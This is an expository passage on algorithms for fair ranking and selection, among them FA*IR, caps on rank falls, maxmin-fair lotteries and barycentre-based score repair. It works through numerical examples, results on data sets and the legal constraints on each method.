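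In the school with ten applicants and four places, group B makes up 40 percent of the pool and holds the fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth positions by score. That list passes the test at every depth, so B gets only one of the four places. A list with nobody from B in the top four would also pass. To guarantee B two of the four places, the school would have to set the target at about 68 percent. The tolerance matters less in long lists, and with a 40 percent target the test requires 34 protected people in the top 100.

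Testing every depth gives even a list made by the coin many chances to fail. With ten positions and a 40 percent target, the coin's list fails if it has no protected person in the first five positions (probability 0.078), or exactly one there and none in the next four (0.034). The total is 11.1 percent, more than the intended α of 10 percent. The correction lowers the significance level of each test until the failure rate of the whole list returns to α. In short lists the rate cannot always match α exactly, because the minimums are whole numbers. In this example, lowering the level to just under 0.078 moves the first guaranteed position from fifth to sixth, and the failure rate falls from 11.1 to 8.7 percent. In a list of 100, the level drops from 0.1 to about 0.02, and the minimum in the top 100 drops from 34 to 30.

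The algorithm builds a list that passes by sorting the protected group and everyone else into two queues, each in score order, and filling the positions from the top. If the table requires another protected person at a position, the algorithm takes the first one in the protected queue. Otherwise it takes the higher scorer of the two people at the front. Either way, nobody overtakes a higher scorer from their own group. With a target of 70 percent, the school's list begins with the applicant who scored 95. The second position must go to B, so the applicant with 82 takes it. The third goes to the applicant with 90, and the fourth, which must also go to B, goes to the applicant with 75. A minimum share of two selects the same four people.

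### Drawing names from a hat

The coin test does not account for the pool of applicants shrinking as positions are filled. Each time someone from group A takes a position, group B makes up a larger share of the applicants who remain. *hyperFA*IR* therefore replaces the coin with drawing names from a hat without putting them back. The chance that the first four of the school's ten names all come from A is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7, or about 0.07. This is below 0.1, so the new test requires one B applicant in the top four, where the coin test required none. It requires a second B applicant by the seventh position, two positions earlier than the coin test did.

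The two tests differ noticeably once an institution selects more than about 10% of the pool, and the school in the example selects 40%. They are nearly the same for a search engine that shows ten results out of millions.

The correction for repeated testing is harder to calculate for the hat, so the method uses simulation. It shuffles the group labels about a million times, records the worst test result from each shuffled list, and sets the test level so that only a fraction α of the shuffled lists fail. The school's ten applicants need no correction, because a shuffled list fails about 9 percent of the time without one.

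The hat test, which treats a ranking as names drawn from a hat, also checks the bottom of the list. If the protected group has unusually few people in the top 30 of 100, it has unusually many in the bottom 70, and the two events have the same probability. The coin-flip test lacks this symmetry. The two tests disagreed on one of three student cohorts at an elite university that ranked students by their grades. The last woman appeared about 70 percent of the way down, so only men ranked below her. The hat test flagged the list, giving it a probability of 1.7 percent, but the coin-flip test did not. Both tests flagged another cohort, of 56 students, in which poorer students made up 58 percent of the group but ranked lower than chance would suggest.

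A target above the protected group's share of the pool can also leave the other group with the whole bottom of the list. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are protected and the target is 50 percent. A list that keeps to the target uses up all 30 by about the 60th position, and the last 40 positions go entirely to others. *hyperFA*IR* softens this by giving each protected person extra tickets in the hat. With a target ρ and a pool share p, the number of tickets per person is

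ω = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 − p) / p]

which is 2.33 here. The first draw then picks a protected person half of the time, and the chance shrinks as the hat runs out of them.

The hat changes how many protected people a list must contain, but it doesn't limit how far the people they displace can be pushed down. A list with too few protected people goes through the same two-queue procedure as before.

### A small total loss can hide a long fall

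Zehlike and colleagues measure a displaced person's loss as the difference between their score and the lowest score among the people ranked above them, if that score is lower. Selection utility is the largest loss among people left off the list, and ordering utility is the largest among people on it. They write both as negative numbers, so zero is best. When the school's list is 95, 82, 90, 75, the applicant with 85 has a loss of 10 because someone with 75 gets a place, and the applicant with 90 has a loss of 8 because someone with 82 ranks higher.

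Among all lists that meet the minimums and keep the order within each group, the algorithm provably minimizes the largest loss among excluded people, then the largest loss among those on the list. This works because each queue supplies its best members first, so the number of protected people on the list determines exactly who they are. Every protected person beyond the required number who would not have got in by score displaces someone with a higher score.

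The largest loss can still be large even when it is as small as the minimums allow. The researchers ranked several real groups, including German borrowers by credit rating and US defendants by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The table compares their lists with the lists in score order. Its total loss is based on the sum of the scores, each divided by a logarithm of the person's position, so the top positions count most.

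| List | Favoured group | Share by score alone | Share after | Total loss | Places lost by the worst-treated person on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1,000 lowest-risk defendants | Black defendants | 25% | 46% | 1.4% | 319 |
| COMPAS, same | men | 73% | 77% | under 0.01% | 161 |
| German credit, top 100 | under 35 | 24% | 50% | 0.9% | 30 |
| German credit, top 100 | under 25 | 9% | 15% | 0.2% | 7 |
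| SAT, top 1,500 students | women | 49% | 57% | 0.04% | 365 |

In the SAT list, one student lost 365 places while the total barely changed. That student's largest score gap was only 1.7 percent of the scale, but scores near the top are so close together that a gap this small covers hundreds of students. The researchers also tried giving each protected person the score of someone at the same percentile of the other group, much as the US Employment Service did. The largest drop was then 393 places in the COMPAS list, where the protected group was Black defendants, and 36 in the credit list, where it was people under 35. In the SAT list, the largest drop under this method was only 241 places.

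Gorantla and colleagues point out that one list can have a smaller total loss than another and still treat an individual worse. In a version of their example, 16 candidates have scores from 1.00 down to 0.85 in steps of 0.01. The top eight are from group A and the rest from group B, and the rule requires equal numbers from each group throughout the list. The new list alternates between the groups, which moves the eighth candidate down to 15th and lowers the discounted total score by 0.6 percent.

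In the second case only the top four are from A, and the rule lets A have one position in every four. The fourth candidate falls to 13th, more than three times as far down the list. Fewer people move down than in the first case, so the total drops by only 0.4 percent, but each of them moves further.

### A limit on the fall itself

Gorantla and colleagues therefore directly limit how far a person can fall by capping the ratio of their new rank to their old one at γ. The school needs a γ of at least 5/3 to give B two places.

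The limit also guarantees that at least K/γ (rounded down) of the original top K stay in the top K. If γ is 2 and the school has four places, the top two applicants cannot lose theirs. Lower-ranked applicants can fall more places, so with the same γ the applicant ranked 300th can fall to 600th.

No designer can set γ as low as they like, because a rule about group shares forces some falls. Suppose that at most a fraction c of any block of the list may come from group A, and that all n members of A happen to hold the top n positions by score. If nobody may fall by more than a factor of γ, the first γn positions must contain all n of them. But the rule allows at most cγn members of A in those positions. So cγn must be at least n, which means

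γ ≥ 1/c

If group A may hold at most half of each block, the limit on how far a candidate can fall must be at least a factor of 2. If A may hold at most 60 percent, the limit must be at least 1.67. When every group has a ceiling, the smallest ceiling sets the bound, because in the worst case that group's members rank highest. A ceiling of 10 percent on a small group could force one of its members to fall by a factor of 10. A minimum for one group acts as a ceiling on everyone else. Black defendants make up 55 percent of the COMPAS data that Gorantla and colleagues used, so guaranteeing them that share leaves 45 percent for others and gives a bound of 2.2. Guaranteeing women their 19 percent gives a bound of only 1.2.

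These bounds describe the worst possible starting order. The school needs only 5/3 and not 2, because one member of B is already fourth.

Their algorithm keeps to the limit by making room in the list before it fills the positions. In an example with the same ten applicants, each block of four positions can hold at most two members of A.

1. Split the original list into pairs, and put one pair at the start of each block. This leaves two gaps per block, and nobody has fallen by more than a factor of 2.
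2. Go through the gaps from the top. Fill each one with the highest-ranked person further down whose group still has room in that block. People move only upwards in this step, so the limit still holds.
3. Close up any gaps left at the end by moving people up.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 95 A | 90 A | | | 85 A | 82 B | | | 80 A | 75 B |
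| At the end | 95 A | 90 A | 82 B | 75 B | 85 A | 80 A | 65 B | 50 B | 70 A | 60 A |

After step 1, the other four applicants are below the tenth position. The applicant who scored 85 falls furthest. Because the method applies the ceiling to every block, it also reorders people who were never going to get a place. For example, it puts the applicant who scored 50 above the one who scored 70. An institution that uses only the top of the list could stop after the first block.

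When the ceilings and minimums come to whole numbers of people per block, and every group has enough members, the algorithm's limit equals the lower bound, so no method can guarantee a smaller one for every possible list. A second version enforces the shares in any run of consecutive positions, with a small margin of error. This helps when the first few candidates drop out, because the rest still meet the rule.

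Gorantla and colleagues tested their algorithm on the COMPAS and German credit data, and the largest fall grew as they raised the guaranteed share. They compared it with an exact algorithm that maximises the discounted total under minimums at every depth. On the COMPAS list with a minimum for Black defendants, the exact algorithm reached almost the same total and the same shares, but some people fell much further. The two-queue algorithm of 2017 produced falls about as large as theirs but included fewer protected people. For a list of 1,000, their algorithm took 1.8 seconds and the exact one took 301.

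These algorithms all use the original order as the standard. Gorantla and colleagues concede that the true order of merit may be disputed or unknown. If the scores understate one group's ability, a cap on how far candidates can fall also protects positions that members of the other group hold because of that error.

### Sharing the loss among several groups

A different kind of unfairness appears when people belong to more than one group. In *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints*, Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) describe a committee of four, chosen from twelve candidates, that must include two men, two women and at least one person of each race.

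| Scores | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99, 98 | 96, 95 |
| Black | 91, 91 | 90, 89 |
| Asian | 87, 87 | 86, 83 |

The highest total that meets the requirements is 373, from the two white men, the Black woman with 90 and the Asian woman with 86. This committee includes the best men and the best white candidates. Although the requirements were meant to help women and minorities, choosing the highest total leaves out the two best women, with 96 and 95, and the best Black and Asian candidates.

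Another committee consists of the white man with 99, the white woman with 96, a Black man with 91 and the Asian woman with 86. Its total of 372 is one point lower, but it includes the highest-scoring man, the highest-scoring woman, and the highest-scoring white and Black candidates. To compare such choices, Yang and colleagues divide the lowest score selected from each group by the highest score rejected from it, and count any ratio above 1 as 1.

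| Lowest selected ÷ highest rejected | Committee with 373 | Committee with 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Women | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| White | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Black | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Asian | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The method picks the committee whose lowest ratio is as high as possible, breaking ties by the second-lowest ratio, and so on. It uses integer programming, a standard technique that can be slow in the worst case but handles reasonably large problems quickly.

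On this measure the second committee is only slightly better for women, because the Asian woman with 86 gets in ahead of a white woman in both. The difference is clearer on a second measure. For each person selected, it takes the members of their group who scored at least as high, and divides the total score of those selected by the total score of all these members. The lowest fraction for women is 0.32 in the first committee and 0.40 in the second. But the white man with 98 loses his place in the second committee, which includes a man with 91.

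The method protects people only from losing a place to members of their own group. In the ten-applicant school, the rules described so far select the best members of A and the best members of B, so both groups have a ratio of 1. The method doesn't help the applicant who scored 85, because the person who took the place belongs to B.

### Drawing lots over who falls

A single ranking that meets the group minimums puts the whole loss on particular candidates. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) spreads the loss by choosing at random among several rankings that all meet the minimums. The method follows the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off, and aims to minimize the largest expected drop in rank for any candidate.

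In one example with eight people, the men rank first, second, fourth and fifth by score, and the women third, sixth, seventh and eighth. In the top three and every longer top section, men and women must each hold at least half the places, rounded down. The best single list moves the man ranked fourth down one place and the man ranked fifth down two, while the other two men keep their places.

The men start in positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. The highest positions the rule allows them are 1, 2, 5 and 7, so they lose at least three places in total in any valid list. A lottery over four lists can share a three-place loss equally, so that each man loses 0.75 of a place on average.

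After the draw, though, an individual can be worse off than under the single list. In one of the four lists, drawn with probability 3/16, the fifth-ranked man moves to first and the second-ranked man falls to fifth, a factor of 2.5. The largest factor in the single list is 7/5, or 1.4. So although the lottery is fairer before the draw, it conflicts with a cap on falls. A designer could draw only from lists that respect the cap, but would then have less room to share the loss.

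In the school, the lottery would give each of the three best members of A a one-in-three chance of missing a place, instead of always rejecting the applicant with 85. The expected total would be 337, a loss of 4.3 percent instead of 2.8. If gaining a place counts as a benefit to share in the same way, the school would also draw lots among the applicants with 75, 65 and 50 for B's second place, and the expected loss would rise to 7.6 percent.

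García-Soriano and Bonchi also tested the method on the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, using the 1,000 best men and the 1,000 best women. Only four of the top 100 were women.

| Minimum share of women at every depth (about) | Worst expected fall, lottery | Worst fall, best single list |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 places | 44 places |
| 20% | 96 | 180 |
| 30% | 186 | 358 |

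At 30 percent, the lottery's discounted total was less than 1 percent below the single list's. Among 1,000 high scorers on the US law school admission test, 362 of them women, the groups' scores were much closer, and the largest fall was only 5.5 places with the lottery and 10 without it.

There are far too many possible lists to examine one by one, so the algorithm starts with some lottery, gives more weight to the people who do worst under it, finds the valid list that is best with those weights, and adds that list to the lottery. It repeats this until it can no longer improve the worst position. The longest run took just under an hour. An institution can publish the lists and their probabilities, let everyone check their own expected position, and then hold the draw in public.

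People may accept a lottery for the order of search results because a site shows them thousands of times and the positions average out. University admission happens only once, but García-Soriano and Bonchi defend lotteries there too, because the procedure is fair to people even when the result is not. Someone who thinks a higher score earns a place will object more strongly to a lottery than to a bonus, since the applicant who scored 95 could now lose.

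### Changing the formula instead of the list

Another approach leaves the list in score order but changes how the institution calculates the scores. If a score combines several measurements, the designer looks for weights that give the underrepresented group its minimum share while staying as close as possible to the original weights. The institution then scores everyone with the same formula and needs no group data to do so.

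In the example about hidden bonuses, the university had eight applicants and counted the entrance test twice as much as the SAT, a weight of 67 percent. Suppose it gives no bonus and wants at least one of its three underprivileged applicants in the top four.

| Rank with 67% on the entrance test | Entrance test | SAT | Underprivileged | Rank with 45% on the entrance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.8 | no | 2 |
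| 2 | 7.2 | 8.6 | no | 1 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 2.0 | no | 5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 8.0 | no | 3 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.2 | no | 6 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.2 | yes | 7 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 7.1 | yes | 4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | yes | 8 |

With two tests, a computer can find the weight at which each pair of applicants ties, sort these weights, and check the list that applies between each weight and the next, moving outwards from 67 percent. The first list that meets the goal appears just below 45.5 percent, where the seventh applicant overtakes the third. With more tests, the ties become lines and planes that divide the space of possible weights into regions. The number of regions grows very quickly, so a program has to search more selectively.

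The new formula helps and hurts different applicants than a bonus would. With the original weights, a bonus of just over 3 points would lift the sixth applicant into the top four in place of the fourth. With the new weights, the seventh applicant gets in and the third drops out. The fourth applicant, who is not underprivileged, moves up, and the sixth, who is underprivileged, moves down. Someone can therefore end up ranked below a member of their own group whom they used to outrank, which the two-queue algorithm never allows.

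Choosing the closest weights does not limit how far anyone falls. If many applicants have nearly equal scores, a small change in the weights can move one of them a long way. The designer can cap the fall and reject any weights that exceed the cap, but then no weights may qualify. In this example, the first-ranked applicant falls to second or lower under all weights that meet the goal, so a limit on γ below 2 rules them all out.

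After the New Haven firefighters' case, an American employer would also have to set the new formula in advance, using past applicants, so the formula might miss its target with future applicants, as bonuses can.

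## Moving score distributions part of the way towards each other

A designer can also change the scores before anyone draws up a list. The US Employment Service did this by removing the whole gap between racial groups' test scores. Computer scientists have since developed ways to remove a chosen part of the gap, so a single setting limits the transfer between groups.

### Repairing the data

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for employers and lenders who base decisions on a statistical model. If nobody can tell from the data which group a person belongs to, no model that uses the data can treat the groups very differently. The method therefore takes each value, such as a test score, finds its percentile within the person's group, and replaces it with the value at the same percentile of a "median" distribution that lies between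 the groups' distributions.

In an example with invented SAT scores, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The middle distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. That man gains 125 points, while an average man gains 75. A fixed bonus, like Boston's, cannot vary the gain with a person's score.

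Full repair can destroy information that the model needs, so Feldman and colleagues also let the user move each value only a fraction of the way. At one half, the woman's 750 becomes 687.5 and the man's 500 becomes 562.5. This method keeps the order within each group. They also tried a version that measures the move in steps between the groups' values instead of in points. Suppose people at the same percentile of five groups have 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90. The middle value is 60, two steps below 90. Moving the 90 halfway there in points gives 75, while moving it halfway in steps gives 70. The step version uses only values that occur in the data, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group.

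The loss of accuracy varied widely between data sets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy so that random guessing scores 50 percent. When a model used census records of 48,842 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000, full repair by sex lowered its accuracy from about 74 to 72 percent. In the records of 1,000 German borrowers, full repair by age lowered accuracy from about 72 to 50 percent, which made the model useless. Some partial repairs overshot, so that the underrepresented group did better than the other, which Feldman and colleagues regard as unfair to the majority.

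### One setting from 0 to 1

Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, apply a similar idea to the score that comes out of a model. Meike Zehlike also co-wrote *FA\*IR*, Philipp Hacker is a legal scholar and Emil Wiedemann a mathematician. In their Continuous Fairness Algorithm, a setting θ (theta) says how far each group's scores move towards a common middle distribution, called the barycentre. When each person has a single score, the rule is

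new score = (1 − θ) × old score + θ × score at the same percentile of the barycentre

With two groups, the barycentre's score at each percentile is the average of the two groups' scores at that percentile, weighted by group size.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large and their scores form bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. A averages 60 and B averages 50, so the barycentre is a bell curve centred on 55. The institution selects everyone who scores at least 70.

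| θ | Average score of A and B | Selected from A and B with a cutoff of 70 | Cutoff that keeps the number of places | Selected from A and B with that cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 50 | 15.9% and 2.3% | 70 | 15.9% and 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 57.5 and 52.5 | 10.6% and 4.0% | 68.8 | 13.0% and 5.2% |
| 1 | 55 and 55 | 6.7% and 6.7% | 68.4 | 9.1% and 9.1% |

The adjustment lowers A's scores and raises B's. With θ at 0.5, a member of A who scored 72 drops to 69.5 and misses the cutoff, while a member of B who scored 68 rises to 70.5 and passes.

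If the cutoff stays at 70, the institution also selects fewer people. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it selects 181 at θ = 0 and 134 at θ = 1. Group A loses 92 places and group B gains 44, so more than half of the places A loses go to nobody. This could happen at a bank that lends to everyone above a fixed score. A school with a fixed number of places would instead lower its cutoff to 68.4, and B would gain every place that A loses.

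When the groups' scores are equally spread, θ limits the bonus, which here is 10θ points. The National Research Council's committee in effect proposed a θ of 0.91 when it suggested adding 91 percent of the gap to minority applicants' scores.

At θ = 1 everyone's place in the list depends only on their percentile within their own group, as it did at the Employment Service. Any other common target distribution would produce the same list, so the choice of a middle distribution matters most when the score itself has consequences, such as when a bank uses it to set an interest rate.

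The weights determine which group's scores move more. If A made up 80 percent of the applicants, the barycentre would average 58, so at θ = 1 group A would fall by 2 points and group B would rise by 8. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, point out that a designer can also weight the groups equally, or give the smaller one more weight, which pushes the majority's scores towards the minority's. If the weights match the groups' sizes, the population's average score stays the same at every θ. If the scores were salaries, for example, the employer's wage bill would not change.

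### Why the barycentre loses least

Zehlike and colleagues measure the loss to the institution as the average squared difference between old and new scores, so one move of 10 points counts as much as four moves of 5. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least loss.

Suppose the designer has already chosen the common distribution. Two members of A score 60 and 70, and their new scores must be 55 and 65 in some order. If they keep their order, the squared changes in their scores add up to 25 + 25 = 50. If they swap, the sum is 25 + 225 = 250. Since the same is true of any two people in a group, the method with the smallest total squared change keeps everyone in order and sends each person to the same percentile of the new distribution.

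The designer can then solve the problem separately at each percentile. If the groups' scores there are a and b, and their weights are w and 1 − w, both must move to some common score x, at a cost of

w(a − x)² + (1 − w)(b − x)²

The average squared change in score is smallest when x is the weighted average, wa + (1 − w)b. In the example, everyone moves 5 points, so the average squared change is 25. Raising all of B to A's level would make it 50, because half the people would move 10 points.

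Feldman and colleagues add up distances instead of squared distances. With two groups, the total is the same for every x between a and b, so it does not single out the midpoint.

The proof by Zehlike and colleagues covers only θ = 1. Chzhen and Schreuder extend it to partial moves. They measure the gap as the groups' average squared distance from their barycentre. Among rules that leave at most a fraction α of the original gap, the straight mix with θ = 1 − √α has the smallest loss. That loss is θ² times the loss from removing the gap completely.

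Halving the squared gap therefore takes a θ of about 0.29, and the average squared change in scores is less than 9 percent of what removing the gap would require. But the gap itself shrinks by only about 29 percent. In the example, the difference between the averages falls from 10 points to 7.1, and with a cutoff of 70, B's selection rate is still only a quarter of A's.

### Two assumptions about the gap

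How much of a gap a designer should remove depends partly on what caused it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities an institution cares about from the data it can observe. A college may want students with grit, for example, but it has only their answers to a survey about it. Since nobody can check the true qualities directly, a designer has to make assumptions about them.

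Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", scores closely reflect people's true qualities, so the institution should treat people with similar scores alike. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, so any large gap in scores comes from how the institution measured those qualities. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) has an example from criminal justice. If the police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, arrest records will make its members look more likely to reoffend than they are.

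Friedler and colleagues prove that equalising the groups' results avoids discrimination if "we're all equal" is true. If the groups really differ, equalising their results discriminates against the group that performs better, whose members get worse decisions than less skilled people in the other group. Some people accept "we're all equal" without believing that the groups now have the same abilities, because they think differences caused by circumstances outside people's control, such as a poor neighbourhood school, should not count.

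A θ of 0 corresponds to "what you see is what you get" and a θ of 1 to "we're all equal". Zehlike and colleagues consider both extreme and offer the values in between for people who think the scores are partly biased. In the example, suppose the test marks every member of B 5 points too low, so that half the 10-point gap is an error. A school with a fixed number of places that uses a θ of 0.5 then selects exactly the people it would have selected with a correct test.

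Zehlike and colleagues also describe θ as a compromise between treating similar individuals alike and treating groups alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) disputes that these two aims conflict. Someone who thinks it is harder for members of B to score 60 does not regard a member of A and a member of B who both score 60 as similar, so they can treat the two differently and still treat similar people alike. On this view, people who argue over θ disagree about how biased the scores are.

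θ's inventors want it to do more than that. They suggest a high θ for decisions that shape people's prospects or meet basic needs, such as school admissions, large loans and housing, and a lower one for decisions that reward past performance, including many job applications. Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020), in *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that a high θ can be right even when the scores are probably accurate. So a θ of 0.5 might be an estimate that half the gap is error, or a decision to offset half of a real difference. Evidence about the test could disprove the estimate but could not settle whether the decision is right. An institution that publishes its θ should therefore also say which of these it means.

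### How the method performed

Zehlike and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 invented people in six equal groups, three of which had lower scores. They measured how far down the list an institution would have to select before each of these groups had at least 80 percent of its proportional share of the places.

| θ | Least disadvantaged of the three | Middle | Most disadvantaged | Largest loss in discounted total score |
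|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53,000 | 64,000 | 95,000 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 46,000 | 60,000 | 93,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 27,000 | 91,000 | 10.1% |

Setting θ to 0.5 had far less than half the effect of setting it to 1. Even at θ = 1, the most disadvantaged group hardly benefited, although all six groups should then have had identical score distributions and reached the threshold near the top of the list. At θ = 0, the method should have left the list unchanged, but it replaced about a quarter of the top 2,000.

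The theory assumes that almost everyone has a unique score. The invented scores were whole numbers between 3 and 88, so on average more than 1,000 people shared each one, which may explain part of the failure. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge that the method works badly for groups that are small or whose scores vary little, and for institutions that select only the top 10 to 100 people. In the 2020 paper they say that each group needs at least several hundred members, so the school with ten applicants and four places could not use the method.

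The results were better on the admission-test scores of 21,792 US law students, just under 6 percent of whom were Black. A class of the 500 highest scorers would have had fewer than six Black students. With θ at 1 it would have had nearly 30, in line with their share of all the students, and the discounted total score never fell by more than 1.2 percent. But the Black share still varied along the list. It passed 80 percent of the proportional level at rank 100, then dropped below it, and stayed above it only from rank 7,600.

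### Setting θ to meet a legal threshold

An institution can raise θ until its selection rates pass the four-fifths rule. In the example with a cutoff of 70, B's selection rate is 14 percent of A's when θ is 0 and 38 percent when θ is 0.5. It reaches the required 80 percent only when θ is about 0.89. If the institution selected half of all applicants, a θ of 0.72 would be enough.

Zehlike and colleagues think θ has a legal advantage over quotas because, like a bonus, it lets B win more places in years when its members do well. This advantage shrinks as θ grows. At θ = 1 both groups have the same selection rate however well their members do, so the rule works as a quota.

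An American employer could not use the method to adjust test scores by race or sex at any value of θ. European law also limits the method, because it does not allow an automatic preference once candidates have been ranked. Hacker and colleagues suggest that a person should review only the cases that raise a special legal issue, such as individual hardship, because checking every change in a large data set would cost too much.

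In insurance, by contrast, European law pushes towards a θ of 1. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers may not use a customer's sex to set prices, although statistics showed that women were safer drivers. Zehlike and colleagues propose moving men's and women's risk scores fully onto their barycentre. Men would pay less and women more. The adjusted scores would no longer reveal a driver's sex, but the insurer would need to know it to calculate them.

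The method can also hurt the group it is meant to help. Suppose B has an unusually good year and averages 65 while A averages 60. A θ of 0.5 lowers B's average to 63.75 and raises A's to 61.25. The minimum shares in *FA\*IR* would leave this ranking unchanged. Zehlike and colleagues recommend checking how the groups scored before choosing θ, or dividing a group into a stronger and a weaker part and moving the stronger part less.

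θ can also differ between groups. If evidence shows that credit scores are biased against Black applicants and against men, and most of all against Black men, a lender can give Black men the highest θ.

### What the newer versions change

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) keeps the barycentre but changes how designers measure the remaining gap. The designer sets the largest permitted gap in points between two groups, then finds the smallest adjustment that meets this limit. The adjustment depends on whether the limit applies to the average gap, the root-mean-square gap (the square root of the average squared gap) or the gap at every percentile.

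Suppose the groups are 2 points apart in the lowest third of their distributions, 6 in the middle third and 10 in the top third, and the limit is 3 points.

| What the limit of 3 points applies to | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Average gap | 0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Gap at every percentile | 2 | 3 | 3 |

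The rule for the average gap subtracts the same number of points from every gap and removes the small ones. The root-mean-square rule shrinks all gaps by the same proportion, as θ does. The rule for every percentile cuts only the gaps that exceed 3. A selective university admits people from the top third, so under a limit on the average its applicants would still have a gap of 6.5 points, more than twice the limit. When the gap is the same at every percentile, as in the example with averages of 60 and 50, all three rules give the same result.

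All these methods need separate groups, which is awkward for characteristics such as age or income. *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) limits the correlation between a person's position in the list and the characteristic itself. Suppose five applicants, in order of score, have family incomes of $90,000, $70,000, $80,000, $40,000 and $30,000. The richer person ranks higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, so the correlation is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. The algorithm swaps neighbours when the richer one is above the poorer one, until the correlation meets the limit. Each swap lowers the correlation by 0.2, so a limit of 0.4 takes two swaps. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no method can meet the limit with fewer changes to the order of pairs.

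Their limit applies to the whole list, but people may care only about the top. The algorithm could meet the limit by moving the applicant with $30,000 from fifth to third, which takes two swaps. If there were only two places, the same two people would still get them. Another version gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in scores, so it swaps the neighbours with the closest scores, but these can also be far from the cutoff.

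*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the partial move to causal definitions of fairness, which depend on whether a prediction would change if the person had belonged to another group.

When each person has several scores, a computer can usually only approximate the barycentre, and the method of approximation affects how much accuracy is lost and how much of the gap between groups remains. In experiments in *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), methods that worked directly on the data sample reduced the gap more but lost accuracy. Neural networks tended to preserve accuracy but leave part of the gap.

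## Minimum shares when the scores themselves are biased

When a test or an interviewer marks one group too low, a limit on total loss can block transfers that would raise the total of whatever the scores are meant to measure.

### A score that is a fraction of the truth

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model a committee choosing finalists for a job. Each applicant has a true value, such as the revenue an executive would bring in. The committee sees the true value of everyone in the majority group but a reduced value for everyone in the minority group:

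observed score = β × true score, with β between 0 and 1

The committee doesn't realise it is doing this, so it ranks everybody by observed score and picks from the top. Some evidence fits this form of bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite research in which evaluators rated women and minority candidates lower than others with the same level of achievement. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) cites a finding that women in management had to show about twice as much evidence of competence as men to be seen as equally competent.

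Suppose β is 0.85 for group B in the school with ten applicants and four places. Dividing B's scores by 0.85 gives the true ranking.

| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 96.5 | 95 | 90 | 88.2 | 85 | 80 | 76.5 | 70 | 60 | 58.8 |
| Observed score | 82 | 95 | 90 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 65 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Group | B | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | B |

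If the school selects by observed score, it admits the applicants with 95, 90, 85 and 82, whose true scores add up to 366.5. If B gets a second place, the applicant with 75 replaces the one with 85, and the true total rises to 369.7, the highest possible. The swap lowers the observed total by 2.8 percent, so a school that capped its total loss at 2 percent would refuse it. The applicant with 85 ranks fifth by true score and would not have been admitted if the scoring had been accurate.

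A third place for B would replace the person who scored 90 with someone whose true score is 76.5, lowering the true total to 356.2. The bias therefore justifies a second place but not a third. The school doesn't need to know β exactly to reach this conclusion. A second place raises the true total if 75/β is more than 85, so β must be below 0.88. A third place raises it only if β is below 0.72.

### Reserving one place

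Since 2002 the US National Football League has required teams looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Many companies have copied this "Rooney rule". The share of African American head coaches rose from 6 to 22 percent by 2006, but comparing two years cannot show how much of the rise the rule caused.

Kleinberg and Raghavan study when such a rule raises the total true value of the people selected, assuming that true values have the same distribution in both groups. They model the values of executives, scientists and performers with a power law, in which a few people achieve far more than everyone else. The chance that someone's value exceeds t is 1/t^(1+δ), so a smaller δ makes very high values more likely.

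In the simplest case, a committee picks two finalists and is so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. The minority is q times as large as the majority. On average, the second-best majority candidate is worth δ/(1+δ) of the best majority candidate, and the best minority candidate is worth q^(1/(1+δ)) of the best majority candidate. When δ is 1, these fractions are 1/2 and √q, so reserving a place for the minority raises the expected total if the minority is more than a quarter as large as the majority.

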